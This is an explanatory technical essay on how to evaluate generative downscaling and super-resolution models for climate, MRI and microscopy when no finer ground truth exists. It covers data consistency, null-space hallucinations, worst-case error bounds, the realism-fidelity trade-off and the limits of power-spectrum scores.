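# Evaluating generative models whose outputs are finer than any available ground truth

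## What does it mean for an output to be finer than the truth?

Downscaling produces a fine-grid weather or climate field from a coarse one, and super-resolution produces an image with more spatial detail than the input image or measurement contains. Generative models, neural networks that produce new examples resembling their training data, are now used for both, with applications to climate projections, medical scans and microscope images. Much of the detail they add has never been measured, so it is hard to tell whether it is right.

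Suppose a coarse rainfall map gives 10 mm for one square, and a user wants separate figures for the square's western and eastern halves. The halves could hold (10, 10), (2, 18) or (18, 2), since each pair averages to 10. The averaging is the forward model, the operation that turns the true fine object into the coarse or incomplete measurement. Every pair that fits has the form (10 + d, 10 − d), where d lies between −10 and 10 because rain cannot be negative. Moving d millimetres from one half to the other does not change the average. Such changes make up the null space, the set of changes to the fine object that leave a linear, noise-free measurement unchanged. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, call components in the null space "invisible" to the imaging system.

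An output has data consistency if passing it through the forward model reproduces the measured input within noise. The three pairs above all have it, and (5, 9) does not. If the truth was (2, 18) and a model produced (18, 2), the output is consistent with the data but wrong in both halves. It contains a hallucination, which means realistic detail that the real object lacks, or real detail that is missing from the output. The coarse average leaves one number free when there are two halves, and 63 when the grid is eight times finer in each direction, because each coarse square then contains 64 values.

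Other instruments have other forward models. An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image. Recording all of them takes a long time, so accelerated MRI records only some and uses software to recover the rest. The null space then contains every pattern built from the skipped frequencies. Bhadra and colleagues point out that these patterns need not be fine texture, so an MRI reconstruction can get a broad, smooth structure wrong too. In a light microscope, the forward model is blur, because light from each point of the sample spreads into a spot. *Computational Super-Resolution* (Tian, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives the resulting lateral resolution limit as about 250 nanometres. Spatial frequencies beyond this limit never reach the camera, so infinitely many sharp images produce the same blurred one.

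### Blurred averages and sampled detail

The older way to train a network for this work is to show it coarse-fine pairs and penalise the squared difference between its output and the fine field. Suppose that a coarse value of 10 is paired equally often with (2, 18) and (18, 2). Outputting (10, 10) gives a squared error of 8² = 64 per half every day. Outputting (18, 2) gives no error on half the days and 16² = 256 per half on the others, for an average of 128. The network therefore learns to output (10, 10), a day of even rain that never occurs in its training data. Planners in a town whose drains cope with 15 mm would conclude from this output that neither half floods, when one of them floods every time.

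*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) explains this more generally. The estimate that minimizes squared error is a likelihood-weighted average over all possible explanations of the data, and an average of valid images may not be a valid image. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, describe the same pressure toward averaging in weather forecasting, where a sharp feature in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it is missing and one where it should not be.

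A loss function better suited to rain reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, tested a single-answer network whose loss function accounts for the skew in rainfall. It reproduced the heavy end of the long-run distribution reasonably well. But on the day with the highest rainfall at any one grid point, it underestimated rainfall by up to 148.7 mm, even after smoothing over neighbouring points.

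A model can also draw one of the possible fine fields instead of averaging them. Diffusion models are now the most common tool for this. Training adds random noise to the fine field of each pair, from a little to enough to make the field unrecognisable. The network takes the noisy fine field, the noise level and the clean coarse field as input, and learns to estimate the clean fine field. To generate a new fine field, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, with the coarse field as an input. *Generative diffusion-based downscaling for climate* (Watt and Mansfield, 2024) uses 100 steps, and *Spatio-temporal precipitation downscaling at hourly resolution based on km-scale regional simulations* (Addison, Kendon and Watson, 2026) uses 2,000.

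The denoising network usually trains on squared error too, but it avoids the blur because it averages only over fields that fit the partly denoised field it is given. In the rainfall example, the unknown d is either +8 or −8 with equal odds. If z is d plus noise of standard deviation σ, the best squared-error guess is 8 tanh(8z/σ²). Early on, with σ = 80 and z = 40, the guess is 0.4, close to the blurred answer of 0. Late in the process, with σ = 4 and z = 5, it is 7.9. The random start favors one storm and each later step strengthens that preference, so a different start can produce the other storm. Several outputs drawn from one model for the same input form an ensemble.

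*Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes CorrDiff, a system that turns 25 km global weather data into 2 km fields around Taiwan in two steps. An ordinary regression network predicts the average, and a diffusion model then generates the departure from it. In the rainfall example, the regression would give (10, 10) and the diffusion model would add (−8, +8) or (+8, −8). Mardani and colleagues adopted this split after a direct diffusion model learned slowly and produced incoherent structures. One of CorrDiff's four outputs is radar reflectivity, a signal of falling rain, which is not in the coarse input, so there is no coarse value that the fine field should average to.

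A draw from the correct distribution has the same spread as the truth and varies independently of it, so the two variances add, and the expected squared error is exactly twice that of the average. In the rainfall example, the figures were 128 and 64. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) treats the doubling as a known result, and *PRISM* (2026) derives it again for a newer class of generator. A model with sharper outputs may therefore be better despite its larger squared error, and ranking models by squared error will tend to favor blurry outputs. Averaging the ensemble recovers the smooth prediction. Watt and Mansfield averaged 30 draws and got a mean absolute error of 0.328 °C for temperature, against 0.384 °C for a network of the same design that they trained on squared error.

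A generator needs correct probabilities as well as sharp outputs. Legasa and colleagues distinguish producing realistic fields from giving each possibility the right probability under the given weather conditions. If the storm hits the western half on nine days in ten, a generator that picks each half equally often will produce maps that look realistic individually but mislead anyone who uses them to estimate risk.

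### Four kinds of missing truth

"There is no ground truth" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

Sometimes the fine truth exists and the testers have hidden it. Watt and Mansfield took a global weather dataset with a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, coarsened it to 2 degrees, and tested whether their model could restore the original for years outside its training data. MRI researchers do the same when they acquire a full scan, delete part of the data and reconstruct the image from the remainder. This allows a point-by-point comparison, but the input is artificial. Watt and Mansfield state that their set-up assumes an unbiased coarse field, which a real climate model does not provide. *Debias Coarsely, Sample Conditionally* (Wan, Baptista and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes super-resolution, which undoes a known reduction,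 from downscaling, which must also correct the coarse model's own errors. In downscaling, the 10 mm may itself be an error. A climate model's output also has no naturally paired fine field, because the atmosphere is chaotic and two simulations drift apart even from almost identical starts.

*Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026) shows this gap in medical imaging. Its clinical evaluation used scans with data deleted after acquisition. The team then scanned a healthy volunteer twice, once at the standard setting and once with a shortened acquisition in which the scanner never collected some of the frequencies. The nearest thing to a ground truth for the shortened scan was the separate standard scan of the same person.

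In other cases the fine truth exists only in a simulator, or only for another region. Addison and colleagues trained a network on output from the UK Met Office's 2.2 km climate model, which simulates rain over England and Wales for 1981–2000, 2021–2040 and 2061–2080. The network takes daily averages of pressure, humidity, temperature and vorticity (the local spin of the air) on a 60 km grid and generates hourly rain at 8.8 km. They can check its output even for the 2070s, because the climate model has already produced simulated rain for that decade. This kind of check, called a perfect-model test, leaves open how far success carries over to the real atmosphere. CorrDiff has 2 km fields to learn from because Taiwan's weather agency runs a detailed regional model. If the trained network were used on a coast without such a model, there would be no comparable fields to check it against.

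In other cases, the truth is available only at scattered points. If a rain gauge in the western half of the example square read 18 mm, the known average would mean that 2 mm fell in the east. In a square with 64 fine values, the average and one gauge would still leave 62 values free. Beucler and colleagues describe generative models that build kilometre-scale maps from weather-station data, and others that refine 25 km ocean winds in tropical cyclones by a factor of four to eight, with satellite radar winds as the target. These observations are real and finely resolved, but they leave gaps in space and time that the model has to fill.

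Finally, ground truth may not exist anywhere. Beucler and colleagues note that observations provide none for future climates. Waiting for those observations may not help, because a projection describes the statistics of weather under a chosen path of emissions, which the world may never follow. In a living cell, structures smaller than the resolution limit do exist, but sharper imaging generally needs more light or a longer exposure. Fluorescent molecules emit only so many photons before they bleach, strong light harms the cell, and fast-moving structures blur during a long exposure. Tian and colleagues write that super-resolved ground truth for the most demanding live-cell work is "often entirely unavailable". In medicine the obstacle can be ethical. *Deep learning-based Intraoperative MRI reconstruction*, a study of scans taken during surgery on 40 patients, compared its network's images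 with those of an older reconstruction method because full scans were judged to take too long to justify.

A single model often goes through more than one of these situations. The rainfall model of Addison and colleagues is scored on simulated data, but it is intended for large sets of projections that have no fine rainfall data of any kind.

### A reference is not the truth

Even the hidden "truth" in many of these tests is only a reference, meaning the data an output is compared with, and it may itself be a simulation or an imperfect measurement. Watt and Mansfield restored ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a weather model fitted to past observations to fill the gaps between them. Beucler and colleagues report biases in the intensity of ERA5's tropical cyclones, and AI forecasting models trained on it also struggle with intensity. A model that matched ERA5 exactly would score perfectly but reproduce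 its biased storm intensities. Watt and Mansfield left rainfall out of their study because they thought ERA5's grid was too coarse to capture how patchy rainfall is.

Regional climate simulations have the same standing. Legasa and colleagues treat one as the "reference truth" to measure how well a network reproduces it. That is a legitimate test, but it does not show how well the simulation matches the actual climate of France. Mardani and colleagues likewise call the regional weather model behind their Taiwan data imperfect, although it incorporates radar observations and several national agencies use the same kind of model in daily forecasting.

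A full medical scan comes closer to the object, but it also contains noise. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* compared full scans with AI reconstructions from a third and a sixth of the usual data. Readers rated the reconstructions from a third of the data above the full scans, which the paper attributes to noise removal. An output can therefore differ from its reference because it is better, and a score that measures only the distance between them cannot distinguish it from a worse output.

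### Which errors matter

Whether the exact placement of fine detail matters depends on how the output will be used. Addison and colleagues want rainfall for flood models. Floods from extreme rain cost the UK about £500 million a year, and engineers often build defences for events with a one-in-100 chance in any year, or rarer. For that purpose, the exact position of a shower on one simulated afternoon hardly matters, and the researchers do not expect to match the simulator in full detail. They need the right frequency of heavy hours, realistic durations and the right change as the climate warms. Swapping (2, 18) for (18, 2) does no harm to a long record if both occur as often as they should, but in a flood warning for tonight it would send pumps to the wrong side of town.

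Diagnosis resembles the warning because a lesion that a model invents or erases in one patient's scan is an error, even if such lesions appear at the correct rate across a thousand scans. The prostate study therefore tested whether readers still found clinically significant cancer. Sixfold acceleration cut the scan from between three and nearly nine minutes to between half a minute and a minute and a half. Detection showed no statistically significant decline, but it trended downward (p = 0.08), so the result does not prove that nothing was lost.

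Even so, the pressure to speed up MRI scans is strong. According to *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, studies in which reconstructions from scans accelerated fourfold proved interchangeable with full scans led to clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper also cites an evaluation in which 100% of fourfold images, 62% of eightfold images and 3% of twelvefold images were judged suitable for general diagnostic use.

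For a cell biologist, an even smaller error may matter most. A thick line in a blurred image could be one filament or two side by side. Both fit the camera's data, but the biological conclusion can depend on which one the software draws.

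## What can the coarse input itself rule out?

The coarse input can be used to check every output, even where nobody has measured anything finer. The check applies the forward model to the output, subtracts the input, and compares the size of the difference with the noise. If the 10 mm in the rainfall example is accurate to within 1 mm, the output (5, 9) must be wrong however the rain was distributed, because it averages 7 mm, which is 3 mm below the input. The output (3, 18) averages 10.5 mm and passes. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. For any forward model f, measurement y and output z, the size of f(z) − y must be no larger than the noise. If a model draws several outputs, each one has to pass.

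The check cannot detect errors in the null space, because moving rain between the two halves leaves the remainder unchanged. Developers can also build a model so that it always passes. *MUNDO* (Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues, 2026) does this for time instead of space, for example when generating hourly weather from daily averages. Its software removes the part of the network's raw output that would change the coarse value, then adds the rest to a simple reconstruction from the coarse data. For the rainfall square, a raw output of (15, 1) averages 8, so it departs from its average by (7, −7). Adding that to the reconstruction, (10, 10), gives (17, 3). A network that produced random numbers would pass too. So does the blurry squared-error answer, because an average of fields that each average to 10 also averages to 10. A perfect consistency score is no evidence that the fine detail is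 right in a model built this way, so *MUNDO* scores the recovery of detail separately.

A tester learns more from a failed check than from a passed one, provided the forward model is correct. Suppose the instrument gives the western half a weight of 0.6 and the eastern half 0.4, while the tester assumes equal weights. True rainfall of (2, 18) then produces a reading of 8.4, but the tester's forward model computes 10. The remainder is 1.6, so the check rejects the true field. It accepts (1, 16), which leaves a remainder of only 0.1 but is wrong in both halves.

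Bhadra and colleagues showed a related failure in simulated MRI. They added random phase errors that the reconstruction methods did not model, and the same false structure appeared with all three methods they tried. A reconstruction that closely fits the corrupted data will pass the check even though it contains the false structure. Similarly, in downscaling, if the climate model's 10 mm is biased, strict consistency carries the bias into the fine map.

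### Mapping the two kinds of error

Bhadra and colleagues separate these errors with two maps. The measurement-space hallucination map takes the part of the output that the instrument could have measured and subtracts a stable, direct inversion of the data, so anyone can compute it without knowing the truth. The null-space hallucination map subtracts the true object's null-space part from the output's, which requires the true object. It isolates errors that come from the method's assumptions about what images look like. The false structure from the phase errors showed up in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map.

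They trained a network on 2,500 adult brain images, gave it a third of the usual MRI data, and compared it with two methods that learn nothing from other people's scans. They measured structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, within the regions that each method's own null-space map flagged, so the comparison between methods is rough. On adult brains, the trained network had a median of 0.84, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other two. On children's scans from an epilepsy surgery dataset, recorded on different scanners, it scored 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76. The benefit of training had nearly disappeared, and the network produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not.

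### How large can the hidden error be?

We can work out how large the hidden error could be even without the true object, which we would need to draw the null-space map. Iagaru and colleagues start from a set of realistic objects, such as all plausible brain scans. The feasible set of a measurement contains every realistic object that could have produced it, allowing for noise. The diameter of the feasible set is the distance between its two members that are furthest apart.

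Let x and x′ be two members of the set of objects consistent with a measurement, and let z be any output. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖, so at least one term on the right is half of ‖x − x′‖ or more. A model that receives the same measurement for both objects cannot adapt its output to the true one. For some possible truth, its error is therefore at least half the set's diameter, and a better network or more training does not change that.

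In the rainfall example, let the distance between two fields be the average absolute difference per half, and suppose (2, 18) and (18, 2) are the only realistic fields. They are 16 mm apart, so every output is at least 8 mm from one of them. The output (14, 6) is 4 mm from the western storm and 12 mm from the eastern one. The even field (10, 10) is 8 mm from both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error, but it is not realistic. An output that is both realistic and consistent belongs to the feasible set, so its error can be as large as the set's diameter. Here such an output must be one of the two storms, and its error is 16 mm if the other storm occurred.

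More noise enlarges the feasible set, and an extra measurement can shrink it. Here, a gauge in either half would reduce the set's diameter to zero.

The bound applies to the worst case, however rarely that case occurs. If the storm hits the west on nine days in ten, a model that always answers (18, 2) is right on those nine. For average error, *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) shows that the lowest achievable value is between 50% and 100% of a quantity computed from the distances between objects that share a measurement.

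To estimate a diameter, Iagaru and colleagues run every object in a dataset through the forward model, keep those that match the measurement within noise, and take the largest distance between any two. Because a dataset is only a sample of the realistic objects, this estimate cannot exceed the true diameter. It approaches the true diameter as the dataset grows, as long as the sampling can reach every part of the realistic set. If a weather archive held only (2, 18) and (12, 8) for a reading of 10, the estimated diameter would be 10 mm and the guaranteed worst error 5 mm. Adding a day with (18, 2) would raise these to 16 mm and 8 mm. A large estimate therefore shows that the worst error must be large, but a small estimate may only reflect a lack of data.

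### Detail transfer

A particular kind of hallucination follows from this ambiguity. Let x be the true object and x + t the same object with a false detail t. Iagaru and colleagues speak of detail transfer of size η when three things hold over some chosen set of noise values:

- x + t is itself realistic.
- Given measurements of x, the model's outputs all lie within η of x + t and at least η from x.
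- For at least one of the noise values, x + t is among the outputs.

For a model with realistic, consistent outputs, and for η up to half the size of t, they prove that detail transfer occurs exactly when the model returns x + t from at least one noisy measurement of x + t and its error on x + t stays within η across the corresponding noise set. This is because the noise can make x and x + t produce identical measurements. An output within η of x + t is then at least ‖t‖ − η, and therefore at least η, away from x.

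Put less formally, if two objects produce the same coarse input, a model that is very accurate on one must be wrong about the other. If it answers (18, 2) whenever it receives 10, it scores perfectly on western storms and moves every eastern storm to the west. This model would rank first on a benchmark made up mostly of western storms. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) had already shown, for linear forward models, that too much accuracy on some objects forces hallucinations on others. Iagaru and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear forward models and add the converse.

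Consistency limits what a model can invent. The measurement differs from f(x) by at most the noise level ε, and a consistent output reproduces the measurement to within ε, so a transferred detail can change the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε. If the rainfall reading has up to 1 mm of noise, a consistent model cannot invent a storm that adds 5 mm to the average.

Smaller errors are harder to avoid. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a model with realistic, consistent outputs that all lie close together will transfer some detail of any size below half the diameter, for at least one possible truth. Models whose output barely changes with noise have the same problem, so adding noise during training does not prevent it. A generator that draws both storms for the same input does not meet the closeness condition, which is one reason to look at the spread of an ensemble.

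They tested the link between ambiguity and hallucination on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The forward model blurred each image and shrank it from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12. They trained three copies of one network to reverse this at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, measured as the typical length of the noise vector. The closest pairs of shrunken digits differ by 0.2 to 0.4, so noise of 0.3 or 0.6 can make two different digits indistinguishable. They inspected the outputs for the first 100 test images and found no hallucinations without noise, some at 0.3, and more and worse ones at 0.6.

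At the highest level, the network turned a 4 into a 9. Given noisy, shrunken versions of that 9, it kept returning a 9, as the theorem predicts. Every output from the networks trained with noise was consistent with its input, so the basic check would have missed all these errors.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. First, the researchers left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network without noise reproduced them anyway, so the omission alone does not explain the errors, but it may have made the noisy networks more likely to replace a 4 with a digit from the training data. Second, shrinking an image reduces 784 numbers to 144, which leaves a large null space. The estimated diameter at zero noise is zero only because the dataset is finite and no two of its images happen to shrink to exactly the same values.

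### Pasting a detail into the null space

Searching for matching objects fails when the dataset contains none. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans, with the data reduced eightfold. A standard reconstruction network could still distinguish the slices whose measurements were closest, which showed that even those measurements differed by more than noise, so the feasible sets they could build from real scans were of no use.

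A user who doubts part of an output can construct an alternative by hand that fits the same measurement. The user copies a detail from another image to that place, removes the part of the detail that the instrument would have measured, and blends the edges. If the result looks realistic and differs in meaning from the output, it could equally well be the truth, and the measurement cannot determine which is correct. If the result looks unrealistic, or the detail hardly changes the picture, the measurement rules that alternative out.

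A rainfall example shows both outcomes. Suppose a model outputs (18, 2), meaning 18 mm of rain in the west and 2 mm in the east, and the user asks whether the storm could have been in the east. That requires a change of (−16, +16), which leaves the average unchanged, so (2, 18) remains possible. If the user instead asks whether the west could have had another 20 mm, the change is (+20, 0), which raises the average by 10. Subtracting 10 from both parts of the change restores the average but gives (+10, −10), and the result is (28, −8). Rainfall can't be negative, so the coarse input rules out the extra 20 mm.

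In the brain scans, the researchers added blood vessels, removed others, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) and inserted a cyst near the pineal gland. All four edited images looked realistic, but the measurements barely changed, and the network returned almost the same picture as it had before each edit. A patient who really had that cyst would have received a scan without it. Much of a larger mass, by contrast, lay in the measured frequencies. What remained after the projection no longer looked like the original mass, so a consistent model could not have invented the mass in its original form.

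These tests used simulated data from a single receiver coil. Clinical scanners usually combine several coils that record signals from different positions around the head, so a detail missing from one coil's data may appear in another's.

The team also swapped ventricles automatically in 2,000 slices and kept 1,686 after removing, among others, pairs that could be distinguished from their measurements. They measured distance only around the ventricle, because averaging over the whole image dilutes local errors. A 10 × 10 pixel patch, for example, makes up about 0.1% of a 320 × 320 slice. The network's worst error was usually more than half the estimated diameter, but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full estimated diameter, which is unsurprising when each feasible set contains only two images.

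The search found more to compare in Sentinel-2 satellite images, which a diffusion model sharpened from 10 m to 2.5 m per pixel. The 179 image pairs were too few to contain matches, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each with 4 × 4 coarse pixels. Many patches then had several feasible versions. The model's worst error was often close to half the estimated diameter, which suggests that it was predicting something near the middle of the possibilities and avoiding sharp detail. Because the patches were compared without their surroundings, some of the alternatives put farmland in the middle of a forest. These fit the coarse pixels, but an analyst would probably dismiss them.

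Pasting showed that a change from buildings in good condition to damaged ones lay almost entirely in the null space, meaning it barely affected the coarse image, so that image alone can't determine which version is right. An attempt to erase a group of houses only blurred them, because their presence had left a trace in the coarse pixels. An analyst could therefore trust any output consistent with the coarse image to show correctly that houses were there.

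Pasting requires a known, linear forward model, and both methods rely on someone's judgement of what is realistic. That judgement is hardest for rare objects. A feasible set built from ordinary brains leaves out the unusual tumour that a doctor most needs to consider, and so understates the ambiguity.

### Realism against fidelity

The even field (10, 10) had the lowest worst-case error but did not look like real rain. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved that fidelity and realism conflict in general. They measure fidelity by the average error against the truth, and realism by how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of real images. With one common measure of the mismatch, the best possible judge tells real from generated images with probability ½ + ½ × mismatch. The mismatch is 0 when realism is perfect, so the judge can only guess, and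 it reaches its maximum of 1 in cases like even rain and real storms, which the judge would always tell apart.

By their theorem, allowing more average error never increases the smallest mismatch a model can reach, whichever measure of error the tester chooses. The proof assumes that the measurement does not determine the object and that the model's output depends on the object only through the measurement. If the mismatch measure is also convex, as most common ones are, the trade-off is steepest at the ends, so near perfect realism a small further gain in realism requires a large increase in error.

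Perfect realism never requires more than twice the squared error of the best guess, which is the error of a random draw, and sometimes it requires much less. Suppose the truth has mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement Y adds independent noise of variance 1, both following bell curves. The best guess, Y/2, has a squared error of 0.5, so a random draw has an error of 1. But the rescaled guess Y/√2 has the same overall distribution as the truth, and its error is only 0.59. It counts as perfectly realistic because the definition pools all outputs, although for any single measurement it gives one fixed answer and doesn't show how uncertain the truth remains.

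Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) apply a stricter standard in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, under which outputs must have the right distribution for each measurement separately. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy as the error. If the standard is met perfectly, the error is the difference between the truth and a random draw from the same distribution. Its entropy power is at least the sum of theirs, and therefore at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. In their bell-curve example, this factor falls quickly as the standard relaxes, from 2 at a mismatch of 0 to 1.41 at 0.1 and 1.07 at 1.

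Cohen and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a measure of hallucination, which is questionable. Suppose the storm is equally likely to be in either half and, once its position is known, the rainfall has a standard deviation of only 0.5 mm. The entropy power is then only 1 mm², although even the guess that minimizes squared error has a mean squared error of about 64 mm². Entropy depends on how many possibilities remain but not on how far apart they are. Estimating the entropy of whole images is impractical, so their experiments on photographs used an upper bound computed from the covariance of the errors. This bound is closely tied to squared error, so the strong relationship they report between uncertainty and squared error is partly a result of how they measured uncertainty.

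They suggest that developers might put safety ahead of visual quality. In medicine, it isn't obvious which end of the trade-off is safer. If half of the scans that fit the data contain a small lesion, the image with the lowest squared error shows the lesion at half strength, and a radiologist may mistake it for noise.

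## Does a realistic power spectrum show that the detail is real?

A blurred field can pass the coarse-input check, so researchers test whether an output has a realistic amount of fine detail by computing its power spectrum, the variance of a field or image at each spatial scale. High power at long wavelengths means strong contrasts between broad areas, while at short wavelengths it means rough texture. *AirCast-SR* (2026), which describes a generative model for kilometre-scale weather, takes a close spectral match as evidence of physical realism, even though the model's values can correlate less well with the reference than those of a conventional forecast. A match shows that the output has the right amount of variation at each scale, but not that the variation is in the right place or even that it looks like weather.

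### From a map to decibels

Brinkerhoff and Fischer (2026) describe the usual calculation in *Conditional Flow Matching for Probabilistic Downscaling of Maximum 3-day Snowfall in Alaska*. They first fade the map out towards its edges, because the mismatch between opposite edges would otherwise show up as fine detail in the Fourier transform. The transform splits the map into waves of different lengths and directions, and the squared amplitude of each wave is its power. Averaging the power of waves of similar length across all directions gives the radially averaged power spectrum.

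Four rainfall values along a line are enough to show the arithmetic, although a line has no directions to average over. The transform of (4, 0, 0, 0) has an amplitude of 4 for the constant part (the total rainfall), for the wave four points long and for the wave two points long, so the power is 16 at all three scales. The blurred version (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the same total, so the constant part still has a power of 16, but the power of each wave falls to 4.

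The log-spectral distance reduces the comparison of two spectra to one number. In the definition given by *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022), the tester takes the ratio of true to generated power at each of N scales, converts it to decibels, and takes the root mean square:

distance = √( (1/N) Σ [10 log₁₀(P_true / P_generated)]² )

A factor of 2 is about 3 dB and a factor of 10 is 10 dB. The blurred field has errors of 0, 6 and 6 dB, which gives a distance of 4.9 dB. Because the distance uses a logarithm, a fine scale with little variance counts as much as a broad scale with a lot of variance.

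Decibel figures from different papers are not always comparable. The 2022 rainfall paper computes a distance for each image and then averages them. *Further analysis of cGAN* (Cooper, McRae and colleagues, 2023) averages the spectra over all dates before computing the distance. Suppose the true power is 10 on two days and a model produces 1 on the first and 19 on the second. The daily errors are 10 and 2.8 dB, but the averaged spectra match exactly. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for regional climate downscaling, labels its distance in decibels but prints the formula without the factor of 10. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) divides each spectrum by its total power and compares only the shape, so a model with half the right variance at every scale would pass.

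### Blur and noise

Too little power at short wavelengths indicates blur, and too much indicates spurious noise. Brinkerhoff and Fischer coarsened simulated snowfall over coastal Alaska from 4 km to 64 km and trained a generative model to restore the lost detail. The model's power was wrong by a factor of 1.38 on average, compared with 14 for altitude-corrected interpolation. But interpolation adds hardly any fine detail, so it is an easy baseline to beat on this measure. When errors in opposite directions are allowed to cancel, the model's power is 0.86 times the correct value, a slight overall shortage.

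An average over scales can hide a fault that affects only a few of them. In *Less is more*, Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on eight months of simulated weather around Montreal and Ottawa to turn 32 km fields into 1 km ones. One was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates fields while a second learns to tell them from real ones. On a test set that included the hottest weeks in 40 years, the GAN's mean spectral error was 0.29, slightly better than the 0.32 of the researchers' own model, CASPER. But the GAN's spectra turn upwards at the shortest wavelengths, which the researchers attribute to false fine-scale energy from adversarial training. CASPER instead loses variance at the finest scales of surface temperature, where the GAN stays closer to the target.

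One number can't separate such cases, so a tester has to look at the whole curve. With 20 scales, for example, an excess of 10 dB at a single scale gives a distance of 2.2 dB, and so does an error of 2.2 dB at every scale.

### Where the target spectrum comes from

All these comparisons need a target spectrum. Where nobody has measured the fine field, one option is to take the target from theory. Marey and colleagues refer to the k^(−5/3) law, under which the energy of turbulent motion falls as that power of the wavenumber k, so shorter wavelengths carry less energy. The law assumes that energy passes from larger eddies to smaller ones with little added or lost. It gives the slope of the wind spectrum but not the total variance, and it doesn't automatically apply to rain or to temperature in a mountain valley.

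Researchers can also borrow a spectrum from a region with good data, which assumes that terrain and weather produce the same texture in both regions. Or they can take the spectrum from a simulator, as Marey and colleagues do for their actual scores. That assumes the simulator gets fine scales right, but weather models commonly damp their shortest waves to keep the calculation stable.

The remaining option is to extend the spectrum from scales that the coarse data do resolve. *A PDE-Informed Latent Diffusion Model for 2-m Temperature Downscaling* (2025), for example, measures the difference between the spectral slopes of the fine and coarse fields. This approach assumes that the same processes operate at both scales. A small error in the slope also quickly becomes a large error in power. Between wavelengths of 8 km and 1 km, power falls by a factor of 32 if the exponent is 5/3 but by a factor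 of 147 if it is 2.4.

Observations can also be a misleading target. Cooper and colleagues trained a GAN to produce rainfall on a grid of about 1 km. Their reference for the United States was a radar and gauge product with a resolution of about 4 km, interpolated to the finer grid. Data at 4 km cannot represent waves shorter than about 8 km, so the reference's power at those wavelengths comes from the interpolation. A model that generated realistic 2 km showers would appear to have too much fine-scale power.

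### The same spectrum, different weather

Even if the target spectrum is exactly right, very different rainfall fields can match it. If the true rainfall is (4, 0, 0, 0), a model that outputs (0, 4, 0, 0) has the correct power of 16 at every scale, so its log-spectral distance is zero, but it puts the rain in the wrong place and has a mean squared error of 8. The blurred field (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) puts the peak in the right place and has a mean squared error of only 0.75, but its log-spectral distance is 4.9 dB.

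The sequence (2, 2, 2, −2) also has a power of 16 at every scale, but it contains negative rain, which is impossible, and three wet points instead of one. It passes the coarse-input check because it averages 1 mm, as the other sequences do.

The missing information is the phase of each wave, meaning where its crests lie. Squaring the amplitude discards it. Shifting every wave by one point turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 4, 0, 0). Shifting only the shortest wave by one more point, which puts its crests where its troughs were, then gives (2, 2, 2, −2). A storm is a place where the crests of many waves coincide, and the spectrum measures the size of the waves but not whether their crests coincide anywhere.

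*Synthetic Turbulence via an Instanton Gas Approximation* (2025) randomizes the phase of every wave in simulated flows that contain shocks, which are abrupt jumps in velocity. The energy spectrum stays exactly the same, but the shocks disappear. *Morphological complexity of NGC 628* (2026) applies the same procedure to images of a galaxy and explains that, for a field whose statistics are the same everywhere, the spectrum determines the variance and the correlation between pairs of points, but not patterns that depend on three or more points together. Weather fronts and rain bands are patterns of that kind.

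Randomised fields are also a useful control. Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, compare an AI forecasting system and a physics-based one from the European weather centre ECMWF. For each system, they build artificial ensembles whose variations have the same power spectrum as those in the real ensemble. If an artificial ensemble scores as well as the real one, the score reflects the spectrum rather than forecasting skill.

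### Plausible weather in the wrong place

CorrDiff, the two-step Taiwan model, was an early demonstration of how much a diffusion stage can improve a spectrum. Mardani and colleagues compared spectra over 205 randomly chosen times in 2021. The regression step alone produced too little variance in radar reflectivity at every scale. The diffusion step restored most of the missing variance, but left somewhat too little at scales above 100 km and too much between 10 and 50 km. For wind, diffusion added missing energy between 10 and 200 km, but the overall distribution of wind speeds barely changed.

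Mardani and colleagues also examined individual storms, because they considered spectra and average scores easier to game and liable to hide incoherent patterns. For Typhoon Haikui in 2023, they averaged the winds around the storm's centre. The peak was 22 m/s in the coarse input, 33 m/s in CorrDiff's output and 45 m/s in the regional simulation, at distances of 75, 50 and 25 km from the centre respectively. CorrDiff improved the storm considerably but left it too wide and too weak. A spectrum averaged over randomly chosen hours gives such rare storms little weight.

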